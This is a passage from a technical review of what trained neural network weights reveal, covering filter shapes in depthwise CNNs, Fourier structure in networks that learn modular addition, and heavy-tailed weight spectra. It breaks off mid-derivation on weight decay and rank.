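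Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, reduced the collection of shapes to eight. They report that most trained depthwise filters have the form ax + b, where x is one of the eight filters and a and b are numbers. Filters built from the same x can still behave differently, because b can change what a filter does. For example, the one-dimensional filter (−1, 2, −1) gives zero on any uniform area and responds only where brightness changes. Adding 1 to each weight gives (0, 3, 0), which triples the input. Subtracting the mean from each, as the earlier clustering did, makes the two filters identical, even though the first detects contrast and the second passes the image on.

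The strongest evidence that these shapes are useful comes from building them into networks. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) approximated each of the eight filters by smoothing with a discrete Gaussian and then taking differences between neighbouring positions. A reduced ConvNeXt that used only these eight idealised filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one with trained filters. In a smaller test, Babaiee and colleagues (2024) initialised a ConvMixer with crosses, differences of Gaussians and their derivatives instead of random filters. After 50 passes through the training data, it reached 69.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.4 per cent from random filters, but they ran this experiment only once.

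These results show that the shapes are sufficient. The shapes are also unlikely to encode much information about particular objects, since a formula that makes no reference to any object does nearly as well.

### Loops in a cloud of filters

A topological approach treats filters as a cloud of points and studies the cloud's overall shape, rather than sorting them into types as clustering does. A 3 × 3 filter has nine numbers, so it is a point in nine-dimensional space. Subtracting the mean of those numbers and scaling the result to length 1 puts the point on a sphere. An edge detector rotated through a full turn returns to where it started, so edge detectors at gradually changing angles trace a ring on this sphere.

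Persistent homology finds such rings by growing balls around all the points at once. A loop appears when the balls join up in a ring and disappears when they fill the hole in the middle. A real ring produces a loop that lasts much longer than the many loops produced by random scatter. Gabrielsson and Carlsson used this method to find that learned 3 × 3 filters organise around circles, as small patches of natural images do.

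They judged the loops by eye, at a chosen stage of training. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026), in *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, replaced this judgement with a number, the persistent entropy. The formula is the one de Jong and colleagues used for channel width, but each p is now a loop's share of the total lifetime of all loops, so the entropy is low when a few loops dominate. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues also proved how far the entropy must fall when a few loops take over from many.

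They trained 100 small networks on MNIST and pooled the 6,400 filters of their first layers. After keeping only the 30 per cent of filters in the densest regions, they measured the loops every 100 training steps. By their criterion, one loop dominated from about step 500, while accuracy was still rising, and a second joined it from about step 6,000. In 60 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a few loops did not dominate until about step 11,100, after accuracy had levelled off.

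Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues attribute the delay to the data set, but the training procedure differed too. The MNIST networks used Adam without weight decay, while the CIFAR-10 networks used gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. Either difference could change how quickly the filters organise. Training both sets of networks the same way would show whether the data set causes the delay.

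The second-layer results cast doubt on the measure itself. On MNIST, the filters had a dominant loop early in training, when the weights were still close to random, and it was replaced by many others as accuracy improved. A dominant loop can therefore arise without learning. It may come from how the cloud was thinned, which in this layer meant keeping the densest tenth of the points and then 2,000 representatives. Shuffling the nine weights inside each filter and repeating every step would provide the missing baseline. The cloud also pools filters from different networks, so a ring in it need not exist in any one network, since each could have detectors for only a few angles.

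Filters also need little structure to form a circle. In their restricted networks, Frija-Altarac and Toews built every filter from a uniform part, a left-right gradient and a top-bottom gradient. Subtracting the mean removes the uniform part, and scaling to length 1 leaves only an angle set by the proportions of the two gradients, so all such filters lie on a circle even if those proportions are random. A loop in the cloud is evidence that gradients in many directions are common, which is a real property of the weights, but it does not show how the network uses them.

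### Random filters and learned combinations

In separate experiments, Gavrikov and Keuper left the filters at their random starting values and trained the networks to combine them. These networks performed well too.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a layer applies the random filters (2, 1) and (1, 1) to the same map. Neither is an edge detector, but the next step can subtract three times the second output from twice the first. Because convolution is linear, the result is the same as applying the single filter

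2·(2, 1) − 3·(1, 1) = (1, −1)

which is an edge detector. Nine random 3 × 3 filters are almost certainly enough to build every 3 × 3 filter in this way. For 7 × 7 filters one needs 49, so learning the filters should matter more when they are large. The argument also requires that no activation function comes between the filters and the mixing step.

The weights of a single filter can therefore be misleading. A network may detect edges even if none of its filters is edge-shaped. To find the filter that the network effectively applies, one has to multiply each filter by its mixing weight and add the results.

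The whole set of filters is more informative than any single filter, because it limits what the mixing step can produce. If each filter's weights sum to zero, no combination of the filters can respond to a uniform area. If every filter applied to a map varies only from left to right, no combination can detect a change from top to bottom in that map.

How well a filter's shape predicts activations depends on the layer. In the first layer the inputs are pixels, so an edge-shaped filter shows which images will excite the neuron. Deeper in the network the inputs are feature maps, and a filter with a positive centre and negative surround responds wherever the incoming feature is stronger than in its surroundings. The same weights can pick out an isolated eye or an isolated tuft of grass, depending on the incoming feature. The filter gives the spatial relation, but identifying the feature requires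 examining the earlier layers or some real activations.

Swapping filters in a trained depthwise network would measure how much the details of their shapes matter. One could replace each filter with another from the same layer that has the same label, scaled to the same size and adjusted to the same mean, and then repeat the test with filters that have different labels. If swaps within a label reduce accuracy only a little and swaps between labels reduce it a lot, the labels capture what the network needs from its filters.

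## Periodic weights in networks trained on modular arithmetic

The shape of a filter shows at most one step of what an image network computes. Researchers have worked out much more of the computation in small networks trained on modular addition. The input weights of these networks become sines and cosines of a few frequencies, and researchers have traced how the networks use them to produce the answer.

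Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 4 lies between 3 and 5, and outputs one of p possible answers.

### Finding waves in a table of weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. The network first looks up each number in an embedding matrix, a table of weights with 128 coordinates for every number. Following one coordinate through the numbers from 0 to 112 gives a list of 113 weights, w(n). The discrete Fourier transform measures how strongly this list contains a wave that completes k cycles over its length:

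F(k) = Σ w(n) e^(−2πikn/113)

The size of F(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. Frequencies k and 113 − k always have the same strength, so there are only 56 distinct nonzero frequencies. Nanda and colleagues combined the strengths over all 128 coordinates.

The result does not depend on the order of the coordinates. Mixing the coordinates with any invertible matrix, which the later layers can undo, may change the strengths of the frequencies but cannot add or remove a frequency. In a table of random weights, all 56 frequencies have nearly the same power (squared strength), with typical deviations of about 9 per cent. In the trained table, only six frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

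### Adding 3 and 5 with waves

A wave of frequency k places the number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the standard identity does with products:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A similar identity gives sin(w(a + b)). The network then has to compare the sum with each possible answer c, which it can do with the score

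cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For each answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so they can be output weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

For p = 7 and the inputs 3 and 5, the score is cos(2πk(8 − c)/7):

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
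| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer leads the runner-up by about 0.38. Adding the second frequency raises the lead to about 1.60, while doubling the first wave would raise it only to 0.75. The second frequency helps because it gives low scores to 0 and 2, the answers that score closest to the correct one with k = 1 alone.

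The advantage of using several frequencies grows with p. For p = 113, a single frequency scores the correct answer only 0.0015 above the highest-scoring wrong answer. As Nanda and colleagues point out, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

### From the weights to the algorithm

The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. Attention heads combine information from different input positions, in proportions that depend on the input. The training set was 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

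Nanda and colleagues multiplied the two matrices that lead from the ReLU neurons to the scores. The product was a sum of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, plus a remainder less than 0.55 per cent of its size. If the network uses the algorithm above, the combinations of neurons that feed these waves must compute cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). In the network's measured activations, those functions explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance of each combination. This prediction from the weights, about what groups of neurons compute, is far more specific than predicting the number of active neurons from channel width.

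The ablations support this reading. Removing the ten combinations from the activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly (4.73). Keeping only those ten halved the original loss. Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies one at a time from the output scores and found that all five mattered and the other 51 did not. Networks trained from four other seeds gave the same ablation results, but each used three or four frequencies, which differed from seed to seed.

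Networks can share an algorithm and still have rather different representational geometry. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and found that, in all five seeds, a trigonometric function fitted only on the training pairs gave the right answer for every other pair. But the scores of networks from different seeds had a correlation of only 0.45, and their hidden activations had a similarity of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

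### How the pattern forms during training

These networks are known for grokking, which means they fit their training examples early but answer new ones correctly only much later. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, test accuracy approached 100 per cent after about 10,000 passes through the data, long after training accuracy did.

They followed the change with two measures based on the five frequencies. Restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies remain in the output scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples without those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them. The measures divide the run into three phases:

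- **Memorisation, up to pass 1,400.** The excluded loss falls together with the training loss, so the network is fitting the examples without the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, up to pass 9,400.** The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss barely move.
- **Cleanup, up to pass 14,000.** The test loss drops suddenly as weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution.

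The weights become concentrated in a few frequencies mainly during cleanup, so someone who looked only for a clean spectrum in the embedding matrix would notice the algorithm late. The two loss measures show it earlier, but they depend on frequencies identified at the end of the run. To avoid this, Nanda and colleagues suggest computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation.

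### The clock and the pizza

The algorithm above needs products of the two inputs' waves, and attention can compute them because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without that kind of attention by training two versions of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with constant attention. Both learned embeddings that lie on circles, but they appeared to compute the sum differently.

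Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm that adds angles the clock. In the other, the pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre that depends only on a + b, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then gives the score

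|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The effect is visible with p = 7 and four pairs whose answer is 1:

| Inputs | Clock score of the correct answer | Pizza score, k = 1 | Pizza score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

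A pizza network is weak on pairs that lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, which is another reason to have several frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings of the constant-attention network, accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it was 91.4 per cent. The network with normal attention needed only three circles to reach 100 per cent. This ablation changed the embedding weights, whereas the ablations by Nanda and colleagues changed activations and scores.

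To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score depends on a − b. Their measure is near 0 if the score depends only on that difference and near 1 if the difference hardly matters. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with normal attention. As they gradually increased the share of normal attention, the networks changed fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed a larger share to change.

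So circular embeddings narrow down the algorithm but don't determine it. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The criterion is strict, though, because it requires the four directions in which the embeddings vary most to be almost pure waves. A perfectly periodic table can fail if two frequencies are equally strong, because those directions can mix them. But some of the embeddings that failed were really different, such as one whose main direction was a straight line.

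*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) nevertheless calls sparse Fourier representations a universal property of networks that grok modular addition. It bases this claim on three networks, each trained from a single seed. These are too few to outweigh Zhong and colleagues' much larger set of runs.

### One description for both?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. It compares the algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, a neuron with one frequency is active for only some of the possible sums, and combining several frequencies leaves one answer.

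This account predicts that a number of random frequencies proportional to log p is enough to give the correct answer a comfortable lead. For p = 113, the bound implies at least an even chance that four random frequencies produce a lead of more than 0.4. Nanda and colleagues' networks used between three and five. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with p in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings instead use every available frequency.

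Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock occurs in practice. They start from the total input to a neuron in the first layer after attention, which they model as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If the phases φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron with the same frequency, the inputs to those neurons together form a flat disc, the pizza's geometry. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus. In Zhong and colleagues' published clock network, two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of the variance in a group of neurons with the same frequency, as expected for a disc. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with normal attention and those with constant attention had very similar distributions of phases.

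This is good evidence that the two kinds of network are more alike in their first layer than Zhong and colleagues thought. However, the formula has no products of the two inputs' waves, so it excludes the clock by assumption, and the conclusion depends on how well the formula fits networks with normal attention. Nanda and colleagues found two attention heads that appear to compute such products. A shared geometry in the first layer also doesn't remove the difference between 0.17 and 0.85, which concerns the scores at the end of the network. Researchers could test how much the products matter by fixing the attention of a trained clock network at a constant value and measuring how much accuracy falls.

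The two groups also define "algorithm" differently. McCracken and colleagues regard clock and pizza as one algorithm, just as a graph search is the same search whichever data structure a programmer uses. By that definition, the periodic weights identify the algorithm but not how the network carries it out. The phases give some of that information, so the weights can narrow the possibilities further than a list of frequencies can.

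### Why training selects these frequencies

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention, trained with p = 23. After training, each neuron's weights varied at a single frequency w. Its weight from input number j was proportional to cos(wj + φ), and its weight to answer j was proportional to cos(wj + ψ), with ψ = 2φ.

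The doubled phase is easiest to understand if neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. For inputs x and y, a neuron receives

cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ) = 2cos(w(x − y)/2) · cos(w(x + y)/2 + φ)

Squaring the last factor produces a term in cos(w(x + y) + 2φ). An output weight with phase 2φ turns this into cos(w(x + y − j)), the score that peaks at the correct answer. The other terms depend on φ and largely cancel when the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle.

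A test by He and colleagues supports this account. They replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with x² or |x|, but fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance level, with x or x³. The network therefore depends on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as the squaring argument implies.

A neuron's random initial weights contain a mixture of all frequencies. He and colleagues show that, if the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron grows independently, at a rate proportional to cos(2φ − ψ). A frequency grows fastest if it starts strong and with its phases nearly aligned. For neurons that square their input, doubling the strength of both the incoming and outgoing waves quadruples the growth rate, so a frequency with a small early lead comes to dominate. The proof mostly covers squaring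 neurons trained on all pairs, whereas the main experiments used ReLU.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that such an analysis presupposes the Fourier basis, and aims instead to derive the selection of frequencies from the distribution of the training data. Symmetry explains part of the connection between the data and the frequencies. Adding 1 to every a and every answer c leaves the full set of examples unchanged, and the same shift doesn't change a wave's frequency. When training uses all pairs, nothing in the data should therefore cause small weights to mix frequencies.

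The order of the training examples can also determine the frequency. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) trained a network modulo 9,973 on examples sorted with a stride of 99. The embedding weights developed a main frequency of 101, which is 9,973/99 rounded to a whole number, and then its multiples 202, 404, 808 and so on. The task explains why the weights are periodic, but the frequencies may depend on the seed or the order of the data.

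Periodicity can also be hard to see if the numbers are in the wrong order. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) found clear frequency peaks for modular addition and multiplication but weaker ones for division, and suggests that periodic encoding reaches its limits there. Dividing nonzero numbers modulo a prime amounts to subtracting exponents if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 2 is 3², so 6/2 is 3¹. The peaks for division could therefore still be clear when the numbers are ordered by exponent.

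### Number embeddings in language models

Periodic weights also occur in large language models, where their meaning is less certain. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. Peaks appeared at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model examined, including Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, and in much older word embeddings. The same peaks appeared without any model, in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

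To learn what the peaks mean, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text, then trained a linear classifier to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 96 for remainders modulo 2 and 85 modulo 10 with the transformer's embeddings. It scored at chance with embeddings from an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, even though the LSTM's peak at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

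An example adapted from their proof shows how this can happen. Each number n is given a single coordinate, equal to its remainder modulo 2 plus B times the whole part of n/2. For B = 0.01, the first six values are 0, 1, 0.01, 1.01, 0.02 and 1.02, and a threshold of 0.5 separates even from odd. For B = 10, they are 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and no threshold separates even from odd. The wave of period 2 has the same strength in both lists. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for reading the remainder linearly.

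They also replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies. The peaks remained, but the remainders could no longer be decoded. Random weights are therefore too weak a baseline for a language model's embeddings, because a model trained on scrambled numbers also has the peaks. Fu and colleagues criticise Nanda and colleagues for inferring modular structure from a spectrum. This criticism applies only to the spectrum, and Nanda and colleagues also have independent evidence from ablations and checks on activations.

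Training on arithmetic can also make remainders readable from a model's embeddings. When Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition, the result depended on how numbers were split into tokens, the units of text that a model processes. If a number took several tokens, the model had to compute sums modulo 1,000 and learned circular embeddings. If each number was a single token, the result depended on the optimiser.

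A number's embedding is both a row of weights and the vector that enters the network when that number is the input, so its weights are themselves a representation. For deeper layers, the evidence has to come from activations. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) trained classifiers to read numbers from the activations of six language models at every layer, using numbers in ordinary sentences. A classifier built on sine waves did not do systematically worse than the alternatives for any model, which suggests that the periodic code persists beyond the embeddings. But reading a number from activations does not show that the model uses the waves to calculate. Showing that would require removing the waves and measuring the effect on the model's arithmetic, as Nanda and colleagues did in their small transformer.

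## Heavy-tailed spectra of weight matrices

The Fourier transform finds periodic weights because the numbers being added have a natural order. Most weight matrices have no such order, so researchers need a description that works for any matrix. One option is the matrix's spectrum, the list of its squared singular values. Random matrix theory predicts the spectrum of a random matrix, and training changes it in a characteristic way. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney claim that one can judge how good a network is from the shape of this change, without test data.

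### The spectrum of random weights

Take a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, and compute the M eigenvalues of

X = WᵀW/N

Each eigenvalue λ is the square of a singular value of W, divided by N. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average eigenvalue is 1. In a large matrix, the eigenvalues spread around this average according to the Marchenko-Pastur law:

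ρ(λ) = (N/M) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ), with λ± = (1 ± √(M/N))²

Here ρ(λ) is the density of eigenvalues at λ, and almost no eigenvalues lie outside the two edges. For N/M = 2, √(M/N) is about 0.707, so the eigenvalues lie between 0.293² ≈ 0.09 and 1.707² ≈ 2.91. For a square matrix they lie between 0 and 4. If the weights have variance σ² instead of 1, both edges are multiplied by σ².

This baseline can be calculated without simulation and depends little on how the random weights were drawn. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) confirmed in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* that the untrained layers of their networks closely follow the baseline.

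Training can add a pattern to the weights that strongly stretches one direction of the input. Suppose this pattern has a single nonzero singular value, θ√N, and N/M = 2. By a standard result for large random matrices, the pattern produces an eigenvalue outside the random range only if θ is above about 0.84. For θ = 2, this outlier is at about 5.6. For θ = 0.8, there is no outlier, although the pattern is still in the weights. An outlier is therefore good evidence of structure, but the absence of outliers is weak evidence that a layer has learned nothing.

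### From outliers to heavy tails

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined the spectra of many trained networks. In small or old networks, such as LeNet5, a few outliers stood apart from a bulk of eigenvalues that still looked random. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined, the spectrum had a heavy tail, meaning that very large eigenvalues were much more common than the Marchenko-Pastur law allows. No clear gap separated the bulk from the outliers in these networks.

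They arranged these shapes into a sequence of five phases, from random-like to heavy-tailed, plus a sixth in which a few eigenvalues dominate and the matrix loses almost all its rank. When they reduced the batch size from 500 examples to 2, the fully connected layers of a small AlexNet moved from the random-like shape to the heavy-tailed one, and test accuracy rose.

They interpret a heavy tail as a sign of implicit self-regularisation. Regularisation is anything that makes a network less likely to merely memorise its training examples, and it is implicit when it comes from the training process instead of an added penalty. In their account, a heavy tail reflects correlations among the weights at many scales.

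To describe the tail with one number, they fit a power law:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), for λ between λ_min and λ_max

A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, the number of eigenvalues above a given value falls tenfold when that value rises tenfold. With α = 4, it falls a thousandfold. For the n eigenvalues above λ_min, a standard estimate of the exponent is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

λ_max is simply the largest eigenvalue, but someone has to choose λ_min, the point where the tail begins. The program WeightWatcher, which Martin and his colleagues use, tries many values and keeps the one where the fitted curve stays closest to the data.

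### Predicting quality without data

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, applied this method to more than 500 published vision models and about 100 language models. They report that α lies between 1.5 and 5 in nearly every layer of the networks examined in the earlier work. To rank whole networks they used a weighted alpha, which combines the shape of each layer's tail with its size and averages over the L layers:

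α̂ = (1/L) Σ α log λ_max

In four series of image classifiers, models with a lower α̂ tended to perform better on test data. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that α̂ orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. The last column uses the average of log λ_max, without α.

| Series | Models | Weighted alpha | Largest eigenvalue alone |
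|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These high correlations are only modest evidence that the tail's shape matters. Including α improves the ranking in just one of the four series, and a perfect ranking of four models happens by chance once in 24 attempts. Deeper networks in such series are also mostly more accurate, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth would rank them well, and depth is known without looking at the weights.

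In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) offer a theoretical basis for α and α̂. They call the theory semi-empirical because it takes measurements from trained networks as an input. It treats one layer at a time and models a student network learning to imitate a teacher, with the trained layer as the teacher. Under several approximations from statistical physics, the layer's quality is a function of its spectrum. The theory could explain why a layer with a certain spectrum generalises well, but it starts from the trained layer, so it does not explain how training produces the heavy tail.

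### How much does α depend on the fit?

Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, showed that the estimated heaviness of the tail depends on the shape of the matrix. The Marchenko-Pastur law makes the reason clear. If one applies the formula for α to the largest half of the eigenvalues of purely random matrices, the results are:

- 2.1 for a square matrix
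- 2.7 for N/M = 2
- 3.5 for N/M = 4

These matrices contain nothing learned, yet all three values fall within the range that Martin and colleagues report for trained layers. A square layer would also seem better trained than a rectangular one just because of its shape. Choosing λ_min by the quality of the fit would give different values, but the comparison with random matrices of the same shape would still be necessary.

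To reduce the bias from matrix shape, Hu and colleagues cut every weight matrix into smaller ones with a fixed ratio of rows to columns before computing the spectrum. They report that this improves the choice of learning rates and similar settings for each layer, as well as the pruning of language models (deleting weights that contribute little). The α values from earlier comparisons of differently shaped layers are still hard to trust.

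A more basic objection is that the tail may not follow a power law at all, in which case there is no true α to estimate. Thamm and colleagues tested eight layers from four networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, and rejected the power law in six of the layers. In two of those six, a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted significantly better. They agree that the spectra are heavy-tailed, but regard α as a heuristic for comparing them, not as a property of the tail. Martin and Mahoney's claims about prediction can still hold, because α may be useful for prediction even if it is only a rough summary. The physical interpretation, with correlations at all scales, depends much more on the tail following a power law.

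### A correlation that reverses

In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) tested their metric α on about 150 vision models from a competition to predict generalisation. The models were in groups, and those within a group had the same depth and differed only in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

Within each group, models with a smaller α were more accurate, as the theory predicts. But across all 54 models of one task, a larger α went with higher accuracy. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Suppose two shallow networks have α = 3.0 and 2.8 and accuracies of 90 and 92 per cent, while two deep ones have α = 4.0 and 3.8 and accuracies of 94 and 96 per cent. At each depth, the network with the smaller α is more accurate, but the deep networks have both larger α and higher accuracy than the shallow ones.

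The largest eigenvalue showed the opposite pattern, rising with accuracy at fixed depth and falling with accuracy in the pooled data. Martin and Mahoney reply that α̂ multiplies the two quantities, so their errors offset each other, and the paradox does disappear for α̂ on these models. They had proposed α̂ before this analysis, which counts in its favour. But the two errors may not be equally large in another collection of models.

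### Does most of the spectrum stay random?

Thamm and colleagues also looked at the rest of the spectrum. They first measured the gaps between neighbouring singular values, scaled so that the average gap is 1. In a random matrix, singular values repel each other, and a gap of size s has probability density

P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4)

Fewer than 1 per cent of the gaps are then smaller than 0.1, compared with about 10 per cent for numbers scattered independently. The gaps in all 22 trained layers that they tested were compatible with this formula. They also examined the singular vectors, the directions that the matrix stretches. The entries of most of these vectors looked like Gaussian noise. In the fully connected layers of their standard networks, the exceptions belonged mainly to the largest singular values. They conclude that most of a trained weight matrix is random and that a few large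 singular values hold what the network learned.

The gaps are weak evidence for this, because matrices with very different spectra have the same gap statistics. Thamm and colleagues themselves give the counterexample of a network that learns to imitate another network whose weights are random. A perfect copy has random weights too, so no comparison with random matrices can detect what it learned.

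Their experiments on lazy learning show the same thing with real images. In lazy learning, training is set up so that the weights barely move from their starting values. A lazy network reached 50.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent, and the spectrum of its second hidden layer was almost unchanged. Restoring that layer's starting weights reduced accuracy to 42.3 per cent, so the small changes mattered. Thamm and colleagues could see them only by subtracting the starting weights and analysing the difference. A network trained in the usual way reached 55.2 per cent, and its spectrum had clear outliers.

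### Small singular values in transformers

The same group later found that large singular values are not the only ones that matter. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) studied the language models BERT, Pythia (410 million parameters) and Llama (8 billion). They measured how closely each direction that a weight matrix stretches lines up with the main directions in which the layer's input activations vary. A value of 1 means that the two directions coincide.

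In one BERT matrix with 768 input coordinates, the weight directions outside the Marchenko-Pastur range had overlaps above 0.5 with the directions in which the inputs vary, compared with about 0.12 for random directions. Directions inside the range had much lower overlaps, so here the spectrum of the weights predicts which weight directions match the variation in the inputs. In some feedforward matrices, the raised overlaps also occurred at the small end of the spectrum. The matrices that combine the outputs of the attention heads mostly showed neither outliers nor overlap.

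Staats and colleagues then set a tenth of the singular values to zero at a time. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. In Pythia's feedforward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. A direction with a small singular value can matter if the activations along it are large. For example, a singular value of 0.1 acting on an activation of 100 contributes as much as a singular value of 10 acting on an activation of 1.

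The timing of the removal also mattered. BERT's accuracy on a question-answering task hardly changed when they removed the smallest tenth of its singular values before training it on the task, but dropped sharply when they did so afterwards. They conclude that this further training works largely through small singular values. Another possible explanation is that a network trained after the removal can adapt to it. Comparing the effect of removing a different tenth before training would help to separate the two explanations.

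Removing part of a weight matrix can also reduce accuracy when that part was not learned. In another experiment, Staats and colleagues froze the first two layers of a network at their random starting values and trained the rest, which gave 46 per cent accuracy. Removing most of the singular values from those two layers reduced accuracy to chance. The same removal in a fully trained network lowered accuracy only from 53.5 to 50 per cent. The later layers had come to depend on details of the frozen random layers.

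### Learning rate, gradient noise and weight decay

A heavy tail might come from the optimiser and not from the data. Each training step uses a small batch of examples, so the gradient varies randomly from step to step. For a single weight w near its best value, which we can take to be zero, one step is approximately

w ← (1 − ηc)w + noise

where η is the learning rate and c, the curvature of the loss, differs from batch to batch. If ηc sometimes exceeds 2, the step sometimes enlarges w instead of shrinking it. Suppose the factor has size 1/2 three times out of four and size 2 otherwise. The weight then usually shrinks, but occasional runs of doubling make it very large, and the probability that it exceeds x falls as x^(−1.58). A higher learning rate or a smaller batch makes enlarging steps more common and the tail heavier. Martin and colleagues mention this kind of noise as a possible mechanism,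 alongside others.

The mechanism would explain why small batches gave heavy tails in the small AlexNet. But for the same number of passes through the data, a batch size of 2 takes 250 times as many steps as a batch size of 500, and the extra steps could also contribute. Training with both batch sizes for the same number of steps would show how much the noise itself contributes.

The mechanism also does not explain every heavy-tailed spectrum. It produces unusually large individual weights, but trained matrices can have heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed weights, as Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. In those matrices, the tail must come from how the weights are arranged. Shuffling the weights of a trained layer would test this.

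Weight decay can make learned outliers stand out more even if they have not grown, because it shrinks the random starting weights that training does not use. If it halves those weights, the upper edge of the random bulk for N/M = 2 falls from 2.91 to 0.73. Staats and colleagues therefore estimated the variance from each trained matrix instead of using the variance at initialization.

Weight decay can also lower the rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values. Consider two successive layers with no activation function between them, so that only their product matters. To give the product a singular value s, the layers need factors a and b with ab = s, and the smallest possible a² + b² is 2s. The penalty (μ/2)(a² + b²) then amounts to μs. If the data favour a strength t, training minimises

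½(t − s)² + μs

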